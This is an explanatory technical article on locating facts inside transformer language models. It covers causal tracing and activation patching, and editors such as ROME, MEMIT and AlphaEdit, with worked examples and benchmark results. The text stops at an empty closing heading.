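# Knowledge localization as a guide to editing and removing what language models know

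## What does it mean to say where a network keeps a fact?

Knowledge localization is the attempt to find which parts of a neural network are responsible for a given piece of knowledge. The networks are mostly large language models, which learn many facts as they are trained to predict the next word in huge collections of text. Such a model consists of weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, and has no table of facts that an engineer could correct. When a president leaves office, or when private details turn up in a model's answers, the developer can retrain the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining as costly and slow. The alternative is to change only a small share of the weights, which requires choosing which ones to change.

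One family of methods chooses where to edit by first looking for the place where the model keeps the fact. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still works within this "locate-then-edit" framework. Researchers disagree about whether locating a fact helps in editing it, and following their dispute requires some knowledge of the network's internal structure.

### One prompt through a transformer

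Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model first splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has nine: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. In the small version of GPT-2 (2019), the list has 768 numbers.

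The embedding then passes through a stack of layers (12 in that GPT-2), and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream, a picture that comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A layer makes two additions in turn. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing x for the stream at one position, they are:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

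x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from their streams, and adds the result to the current position's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately.

The model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", which has nothing to do with Seattle, so attention has to carry information there from the tokens of "Space Needle". Attention might carry the identity of the building, and a later layer might then supply the city. Or an earlier layer might already have supplied the city at "le", the last token of "Needle", and attention might carry that. The architecture allows both, so a claim about where recall happens has to name a token position as well as a layer.

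After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "of" by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the run that Hase and colleagues show, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

Since the layers only add to the stream, the score for "Seattle" is a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this decomposition and points to its use in localization. The terms measure only direct contributions, so the part with the largest term is not necessarily where the network keeps the fact. An early MLP layer may add almost nothing directly to the final score and still matter a great deal, because later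 layers depend on what it put into the stream.

### The MLP layer as a memory

Most claims about the storage of facts concern the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. The usual reason for looking there goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP layer has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them (often one that turns negative numbers into zero). Written out neuron by neuron, and without constant terms, its output is

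MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

Each k is a list of first-layer weights, the "key". The product x·k is large when the stream x points in the same direction as the key, so the key acts as a pattern detector. Each v is a list of second-layer weights, the "value", which the layer writes into the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern was present. A key and its value together make one neuron. If a network had a key that matched "Space Needle" and a value that raised the score of "Seattle", that neuron would be a memory of the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

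Geva and colleagues found something looser than that in a real network. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for common patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

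The values gave a weaker signal. In the upper layers, the next word a value promoted most matched the word that followed its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it holds for only a small minority of neurons, and the rate was close to zero in the lower ten layers. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2 in a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). Annotators could tie 37% of the words that the model's values promote most to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors.

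So the early evidence supports the claim that neurons detect patterns and write responses better than it supports the claim that each fact has its own location. Neither study tested whether a neuron holds a particular fact about a particular building. The key-value interpretation has lasted nonetheless. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these memories with a newer technique that trains a separate dictionary of features, and found them nearly as interpretable. Editing methods applied the key-value interpretation to whole weight matrices instead of single neurons.

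### Facts, edits and removals

Research on editing usually represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle), largely for practical reasons. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that a triple gives the experimenter something definite to change and a definite answer to check, but that patterns found for triples may not hold for other kinds of learning. Different prompts can also draw on the same triple. "Where would a tourist find the Space Needle?" relies on the same fact as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and an edit that works only for the original wording has changed the model's response to that sentence more than its knowledge of the fact.

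Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new object for an old subject and relation, such as Portland instead of Seattle. ROME and MEMIT, the best-known locate-then-edit methods, do this by rewriting weights in the second layer of MLP blocks. A good edit carries over to paraphrases, leaves other facts alone and does not damage the model in general. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) adds that the edit should stay within a small subset of the weights. This requirement makes small sites part of the definition of success, so good results for small sites may partly reflect that definition.

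Unlearning aims instead to make the model no longer have, or at least no longer show, the specified knowledge. The experimenter supplies a forget set with examples of the knowledge to remove and a retain set with examples of the knowledge to keep. For the Space Needle, the forget set might contain questions about its location, and the retain set might contain questions about other towers and about Seattle.

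A model can have a fact without showing it, and much of the argument over unlearning is about this difference. A model that answers "I don't know" has suppressed the answer, whereas erasure requires that the answer can no longer be recovered. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, sorts methods by whether they are meant to suppress or erase, and notes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) states the difference mathematically. The information that leaks into the output can be very small while the information in the hidden states stays above a fixed bound, whatever the output stage does with it.

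Whether a fact counts as erased depends partly on which recovery methods the definition covers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls a capability erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even though light further training may still revive some of it. Other tests are more demanding. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten answers by adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden states. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that the knowledge was still detectable in the weights and resurfaced under further training, even on data other than the target data. Given these results, a prompt-only standard looks too lenient when an adversary might have access to the weights. The relearning test is stricter. It trains the model again after unlearning and checks whether the old knowledge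 returns faster than the model would learn something new.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The fact is localized in these units" can mean three things. Representational localization means that an observer can read the knowledge from a few units. Causal localization means that intervening on a few units changes whether the model expresses the knowledge. Editable localization means that changing a few weights is enough to alter the knowledge. People easily infer one from another, but a hypothetical network shows why they shouldn't.

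Suppose a tiny network knows a few landmarks, each in a different city. Three of its neurons, A, B and C, take the value 1 when the prompt is about the Space Needle and 0 otherwise. When active, B and C each add 2 points to the score of "Seattle", while A has no effect on the output. The rest of the network gives "Portland" 1 point on every prompt, so "Seattle" wins by 4 to 1 on the Space Needle prompt.

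| Neurons | Can an observer read "Seattle" off them? | Does switching them off change the answer? | With all three off, does restoring these bring "Seattle" back? | Can an edit of their outgoing weights, by 4 points in total, make "Portland" win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B and C | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Neuron A is a perfect indicator but plays no part in the answer. Editing it can still change the answer. Giving it an outgoing weight of 4 towards Portland makes Portland win by 5 to 4, and no other landmark is affected because A is inactive for all of them. An experimenter who saw only the successful edit might conclude that A had held the fact all along.

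The same edit would be a poor way to erase a fact. B and C still push towards Seattle as strongly as before, and any later training that reduces the new weight on A far enough would bring the old answer back. Setting the Seattle weights of B and C to zero would remove their contributions. Location may therefore matter little for overwriting a fact but a good deal for removing it, and evidence about one task doesn't settle whether location matters for the other.

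The first column has a problem too. An observer can get "Seattle" from neuron A only by having learned that A goes with the Space Needle and the Space Needle with Seattle, so some of the knowledge may be in the observer. In practice the observer is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, and it too may supply some of the knowledge.

### Units, budgets and kinds of site

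Each claim is meaningless until someone specifies what counts as a unit and how many units are allowed. In the invented network, causal localization fails the switching-off test if only one neuron is allowed but succeeds if two are. If B and C are in different layers, the fact occupies two neurons or two layers, depending on which unit is counted. Edits also need a limit on the size of the change. If that limit were 2 points instead of 4, no edit in the table would work.

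The choice of unit matters more in real networks. In the 247-million-parameter model that Geva and colleagues studied, one neuron has 2,048 weights, and one MLP layer has 4,096 neurons, or about 8.4 million weights, yet a fact stored in either could be described as local. Neurons may also be the wrong unit because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. A fact could then be compact as a direction in the residual stream but look scattered when measured by neurons.

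Anyone making a causal claim also has to state which kind of test supports it. Switching a part off, or replacing its activity with activity from a different prompt, shows whether the part was necessary to maintain the answer. Restoring a part in an otherwise disrupted run, as in causal tracing, the localization method behind ROME, shows whether the part was sufficient to bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other. B and C are redundant, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

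The opposite case is a chain. In one of their examples, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron, which responds to the two words together. The head, the neuron and both words' embeddings are all necessary, since disrupting any of them breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron's output alone repairs it, because that output already reflects what the earlier components computed. A researcher would therefore find four sites by disrupting components but only one by restoring them.

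Even a necessary and sufficient site may not be the best one to edit. Showing that it is best requires comparing it with other sites, using the same method, the same amount of change and the same measures of success. Hase and colleagues make this point about a common practice in localization research, editing at the suggested site and taking success as confirmation. Such success does not show that edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, that the site was needed, or that another site would have done worse.

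### The assumption under test

The assumption behind locate-then-edit is that one should change knowledge where the network stores it. Hase and colleagues call it reasonable, and it is: anyone who wants to correct an entry in a ledger looks for the page first. A network has no obvious pages, though, and the assumption runs together several things that could each be false while the others hold. Experiments can take them one at a time:

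- For a given fact, do edits succeed more at the layers where the localization score is high than at the layers where it is low?
- Does an edit at the located site beat an edit of the same size, by the same method, at a random site?
- If the experimenters know where a fact is, because they confined its learning to chosen weights, do localization methods find those weights?
- When unlearning may change only the located weights, does it spare the retain set better than when it may change any weights, or a random selection of them?
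- Does the removed knowledge then take longer to come back in a relearning test?

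## How does causal tracing locate a fact?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing and used the results to choose where its editor, ROME, would change the model. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. In causal tracing, the experimenter corrupts the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores one internal state at a time from the original run to see which states bring the answer back.

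### Three runs of one prompt

Hase and colleagues show the procedure on "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. **The clean run.** The experimenter feeds in the prompt and saves every internal state: the residual stream at each token after each layer, and the separate outputs of the attention and MLP layers. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. **The corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le") and leaves the other tokens alone. The prompt still asks for a city, but the embeddings no longer identify the building. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
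3. **The corrupted run with restoration.** The noise stays in place, but at one chosen token and layer the experimenter overwrites the damaged state with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

The tracing effect is the difference that the restoration makes:

tracing effect = p(Seattle, noised subject, one state restored) − p(Seattle, noised subject)

Suppose that restoring the MLP output at "le" raised the probability to 0.60 (an invented value). The tracing effect would be 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599. Hase and colleagues mostly use a fractional version, which divides this by everything the noise took away:

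fractional effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised) = 0.599 / 0.922 ≈ 0.65

A value of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original probability. The fraction makes facts comparable even when the model assigns them different original probabilities. A fact that falls from 0.30 to 0.05 under noise and recovers to 0.20 has a raw effect of only 0.15, but a fractional effect of 0.60, close to that of the Space Needle. The fraction becomes unstable when the noise barely lowers the probability, because the denominator is then close to zero.

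### From single effects to a map

Repeating the third run for every token and every layer gives a grid. In GPT-J, the 28-layer model that Hase and colleagues mainly used, the nine tokens of the Space Needle prompt make 252 cells. Researchers usually draw three such grids, one for the whole residual stream, one for MLP outputs and one for attention outputs. Some cells are uninformative by construction. For example, restoring the stream at "of" after the last layer always gives a full recovery, because the model computes its prediction from that state.

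Meng and colleagues averaged the grids of 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring a single state of the residual stream at the last subject token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar maps, although attention in the first layers had a more visible role in both.

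This average is the usual evidence that factual recall happens in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. But it would look much the same whether every fact peaked there or the peaks were scattered on both sides. Meng and colleagues' figures suggest a good deal of scatter. When they picked the best stretch of MLP layers separately for each prompt, the average probability recovered to 23.6%, close to the clean value. With one stretch and one token position for all prompts, the best they could reach was 15.0%. Picking separately for each prompt accounts for some of this gap, because the best of many cells can never be worse than a fixed one. But some facts plainly don't fit the average. The decisive token was the first word of the name, rather than the last, for both the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric ("Mitsubishi") and the maker of Windows Media Player ("Windows").

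Hase and colleagues plotted the peak layer for each of 652 facts in GPT-J. Many peaks were at layers 1–3 or 16–20, far from the region the average suggests. Only 74 facts had what they counted as a concentrated effect, with at most three other layers reaching half of the maximum. This criterion is strict because they restored five adjacent layers at a time, so even a fact that depended on a single layer would produce a high effect at five neighbouring positions. The small number is therefore weak evidence that facts are spread across layers, but the scatter of the peaks is good evidence that one average layer doesn't describe them all.

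### Carrying a fact and storing it

A large tracing effect shows that a state carries enough information for the rest of the network to produce the answer, but that information need not be the answer itself. For example, when the subject is a single token, such as "Paris", restoring its embedding completely undoes the corruption and gives a fractional effect of 1. This is not evidence that the embedding stores the country Paris is in, because the embedding identifies the city and later layers may supply the country. The same doubt applies to any state early in the network.

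In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues again restored a state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values so that no MLP layer could respond to the restored state. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states evidently carried information that the MLP layers still had to process, while the higher ones already included the result of that processing. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, that their outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

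The experiment is better evidence for the MLP layers than the map alone, because it tests what they do with a restored state. But it still concerns activations, and an MLP layer's output depends both on its own weights and on its input, which all the earlier layers helped compute. Restoring the clean output also restores the earlier layers' contributions, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, so tracing cannot separate the effect of that layer's weights from the effect of earlier weights. Tracing also doesn't change any weights, so it doesn't directly measure what an edit would do. Hase and colleagues conclude that where a fact travels through the activations and where to intervene to change it are separate questions.

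### How the method shapes the map

An experimenter must choose how to damage the prompt, how to measure recovery and how many layers to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied these choices and found that the maps changed a great deal. They tested factual recall with 145 pairs of prompts, mostly on GPT-2 XL.

Researchers can corrupt the subject by adding noise or by swapping it for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did.

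Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, because the model was never trained on such embeddings. Their evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they place 0.58 of their attention on Mary. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads placed 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. Restoring the clean outputs of the earlier heads that direct this attention then recovered only about half of the model's preference for the right name, whereas doing the same after a name swap recovered all of it. So a component can look unimportant in a noised run because the noise has also disrupted the later components that depend on it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping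 instead of adding noise wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

Swapping one subject for another has its own limit, because it misses any component that responds identically to both. Restoring such a component changes nothing. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks, so a map made by swapping them shows what distinguishes them and omits what they share. Part of the disagreement between the methods may therefore reflect a difference in what they trace.

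The results also depend on how much noise is added. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. They found that much weaker noise barely lowered the probability of the right answer, which left little recovery to measure. Which components the method finds can also depend on which token is corrupted. In the John and Mary task, corrupting the second "John" missed at least two of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three under almost every variant of the method.

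**Probability or logits.** Recovery can also be measured by the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a specific wrong one ("Paris" minus "Rome"). Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
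|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is used to corrupt the subject and logit difference is used to measure the effect, the last subject token even has a smaller effect than the middle ones. The last subject token's special importance, one of the main findings of causal tracing, therefore depends partly on the metric.

The softmax function helps to explain why. If a model chooses between only two words, with a logit difference of −4 in the corrupted run and +4 in the clean run, a restoration that moves the difference to −2 closes a quarter of the logit gap but only about a tenth of the probability gap. A restoration that moves it to +2 closes three quarters of the logit gap and about nine tenths of the probability gap. Measuring probability therefore shrinks small effects and exaggerates large ones, which sharpens the peak on a map. It also hides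 components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already pushed the probability down to 0.03, no restoration can lower it by more than 0.03, however harmful the component. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference for these reasons.

**Windows of layers.** Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive MLP or attention layers together, about a fifth of those in GPT-2 XL. To measure how this affects the results, Zhang and Nanda compared restoring neighbouring MLP layers together with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. The separate layers showed only a weak peak.

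Joint restoration might work because layers that achieve little alone have a combined effect, or because it stops damaged information from flowing back in between them. Either way, the evidence applies to the window as a whole and doesn't single out the layer at its centre. The choice of window can also move the peak. Hase and colleagues point out that with a window of ten, "layer 1" means restoring layers 1–5, while "layer 5" means restoring layers 1–10. This gives layer 5 an advantage, and many facts peak there until the experimenter shrinks the window.

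The experiment can also disable parts of a clean run instead of restoring parts of a corrupted one. For example, Hase and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero across five layers of a clean run and measured the share of the original probability that was lost. Zeros can differ as much as noise does from what the later layers normally receive.

### Tracing in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models and present four in detail, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2 XL and a LLaMA 3.2 model, the effects had their familiar peak in early MLP layers. In Qwen 2.5, and in a version of Qwen trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the largest effects came from early attention layers. The second model derives from Qwen, so the two are closer to one exception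 than two.

Their result also shows that restoring and disabling layers can lead to different conclusions. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention brought much of the answer back, but holding the same layers at their corrupted values barely reduced the recovery. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the second method not fully suppressing attention. They then tried a third method, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens still related to the subject. The results again pointed to attention. Redundancy would also explain the conflict, since early attention may be enough to restore the answer without being necessary for it. The third test doesn't fully resolve this, because it measures general associations with the subject and not the probability of the right answer.

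*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found a milder exception in a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Early attention contributed, but the main site was again in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Park and Jo found the same site in LLaMA 3 and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting the next one. The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and broader, even when the comparison included only facts that the models held with similar confidence.

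The general pattern has therefore held in other model families and under a different kind of training. But these replications don't answer Zhang and Nanda's criticism, because they share choices that made the peak stand out in GPT-2 XL. Both studies used noise and measured probability, and Park and Jo also restored windows of layers. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces noise with alternative prompts and learns weights for all attention heads or MLP neurons at once, which in principle lets it find groups of components that only work together.

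Other recent work checks whether a map is stable before interpreting it. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that process images and text, varied the number of tokens restored around the answer. A window of eight tokens agreed best with the consensus across window sizes, and larger windows agreed less well. This agreement shows that a map is repeatable but doesn't establish that it is correct.

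*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) applied stricter controls to a task in which altered inputs make models fail. It treated a model's patching results as exploratory unless the model passed an identity check on at least 80% of examples. Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed, while Gemma-2-9B, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B did not. Qwen2.5-14B passed with 85%, and patching its early layers repaired 73.1% of the failures, but a random patch repaired 20.5%. Because the task is not factual recall, the 20.5% figure doesn't carry over to the maps above, but it does suggest how large an effect patching can have without restoring the right state. The average maps of factual recall do not include such a baseline.

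## How do editors rewrite a fact in a chosen layer?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editor developed by Meng and colleagues, uses the layer and token position they found through causal tracing. It changes the second weight matrix of one MLP layer so that the layer produces a new output at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 because it was at the centre of the tracing effect for MLP outputs.

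### The key and the value

ROME treats the second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns input vectors (keys) into output vectors (values). Each key is the whole list of neuron activations that enters W at one token, so a single fact involves every neuron in the layer, whereas the neuron-by-neuron view gave each neuron its own key.

Suppose the edit changes the Space Needle's location to Portland. ROME first computes the key for the subject, k*. It runs the model on about 20 short random texts that end in "The Space Needle", records the activations at the last token, "le", in the chosen layer, and averages them. It uses random texts because the activations depend partly on the preceding words. When Meng and colleagues left them out, ROME's overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

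ROME next finds a value, v*, that yields the new answer. It keeps the weights fixed and substitutes trial vectors for the layer's output at "le". Gradient descent adjusts the vector for up to 20 steps, until the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Portland". A penalty keeps the completions of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a building.

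The key contains nothing about cities, because "is in the city of" comes after the subject. A question about the Space Needle's height therefore produces nearly the same key as a question about its city, and gets nearly the same new output. Apart from the penalty, little in the method protects the other facts about the building. Zhang and colleagues similarly observed that causal analysis tends to pick out areas tied to the entity instead of the whole fact.

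### The smallest change that fits

It remains to change W so that it maps k* to v*. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs what W already does. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit between them, and solves

minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

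Write D for the change, W′ − W. Because W was already the best fit, the cross terms cancel, and the error splits into two parts:

‖W′K − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖DK‖²

The first part is fixed. The second is the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys, so ROME needs the D that makes this as small as possible while satisfying Dk* = v* − Wk*. Let C = KKᵀ, the (uncentred) covariance of the keys up to a constant factor. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives DC = Lk*ᵀ, where L is a vector of multipliers, and therefore

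W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k* and requiring the result to be v* gives

L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

Nobody can list the keys that a trained model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, including ordinary words as well as names. "Least disturbance" therefore means least on average over typical text. The factor C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions in which common keys are large, but the edit can still greatly change the layer's output for a rare subject without affecting the average much.

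### An edit in two dimensions

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W initially maps every key to itself. The edit should map k* = (1, 0) to v* = (1, 2). The current output is (1, 0), so the missing part is (0, 2). The denominator is 1, so L = (0, 2), and the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1).

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to k* and keeps its output. The key (0.6, 0.8) is not, and its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 2.0). In general, the output for any other key k shifts by

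(v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here the fraction is 0.6, so the key gets 60% of the change meant for k*. This overlap between keys causes side effects.

Suppose someone notices the damage and makes a second ROME edit to map (0.6, 0.8) back to itself, still using the old C:

| Key | Original output | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 1.28) |
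| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 2.0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.04) |

The repair succeeds, but it undoes over a third of the first edit and nearly wipes out the output for (0, 1), which the first edit had not changed. Each edit is the smallest possible change by its own measure, but two in a row can do a lot of harm.

This calculation doesn't use the old fact. The term Wk* is whatever the layer currently outputs, which may have nothing to do with Seattle. If another layer stores the city, gradient descent only has to find a v* strong enough to outweigh that layer's contribution. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several linear transformations in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, on the grounds that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the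 middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing might help find the right region but could hardly single out one layer within it. The algebra would work in any layer, but experiments are needed to show how well the edits work in each.

### Scoring an edit

Keys for similar subjects tend to overlap, so damage is most likely there. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, partly to look for it. In one record, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also has two rewordings of the statement and a list of prompts about neighbours, meaning other subjects that really are based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Three scores follow:

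- The rewrite score (or efficacy) is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, on the prompt used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score (or generalization) is the same share on the rewordings.
- The neighbourhood score (or specificity) is the share of neighbour prompts on which the old object, which is still correct there, keeps the higher probability.

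Meng and colleagues tested single edits in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

| Method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only tested method that did well on all three scores. But the scores are lenient, since they compare the probabilities of only two objects. Even the unedited model gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. An edit that leaves "Glasgow" at 2% and "Ankara" at 1% counts as a success, even if the model's most likely answer is something else.

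### Many facts, several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, comes from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, and inserts thousands together. It replaces the strict condition W′k* = v* with a compromise between new and old pairs. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, this is the main difference between the two objectives. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and those of R are the gaps between the desired outputs and the current ones, the change to one layer is

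Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is again the covariance of ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old pairs count. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the output for (1, 0) would move only halfway to its target, reaching (1, 1). A larger weight protects old knowledge better but makes the edits weaker. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues set the weight to 15,000 for GPT-J.

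MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, on the idea that several small changes do less harm than a single large one. For each fact, it first finds a target value for the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the gap between the current value and the target, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues this way until layer 8 supplies the rest.

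After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 on rewriting, 88.6 on paraphrases and 73.7 on neighbours, compared with 83.5 on neighbours for the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2. Random guessing between the original and new objects would give about the same scores, so a score near 50 can mean that the edits have severely damaged the model.

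### Projecting the change away from old knowledge

MEMIT balances preserving old knowledge against adding new knowledge, whereas *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) is designed to leave old knowledge unchanged. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and computes a projection P onto the directions orthogonal to these keys. For any weight change Δ, ΔPK₀ = 0, so adding ΔP to the weights doesn't change the layer's output for those keys. AlphaEdit optimizes over edits of this form, with an extra term that protects earlier edits.

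In the two-dimensional example, if (0.6, 0.8) is the only key to preserve, the only free direction is (0.8, −0.6). An edit along it can still map (1, 0) to (1, 2) and leave (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but it sends the unprotected key (0, 1) to (0, −0.5). If (0, 1) were also protected, the two keys would span the plane and no edit would be possible. Real keys pose a similar problem because together they have at least a small component in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate.

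They made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9 on rewriting and 94.2 on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored 65.7 and 64.7. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same results with the official code. But with AlphaEdit, the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9, a large drop for a method designed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The guarantee applies to the sampled keys, and CounterFact's neighbours are chosen to be close to the edited subjects, so many of them probably have keys that the sample doesn't fully cover.

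### Where the layers come from

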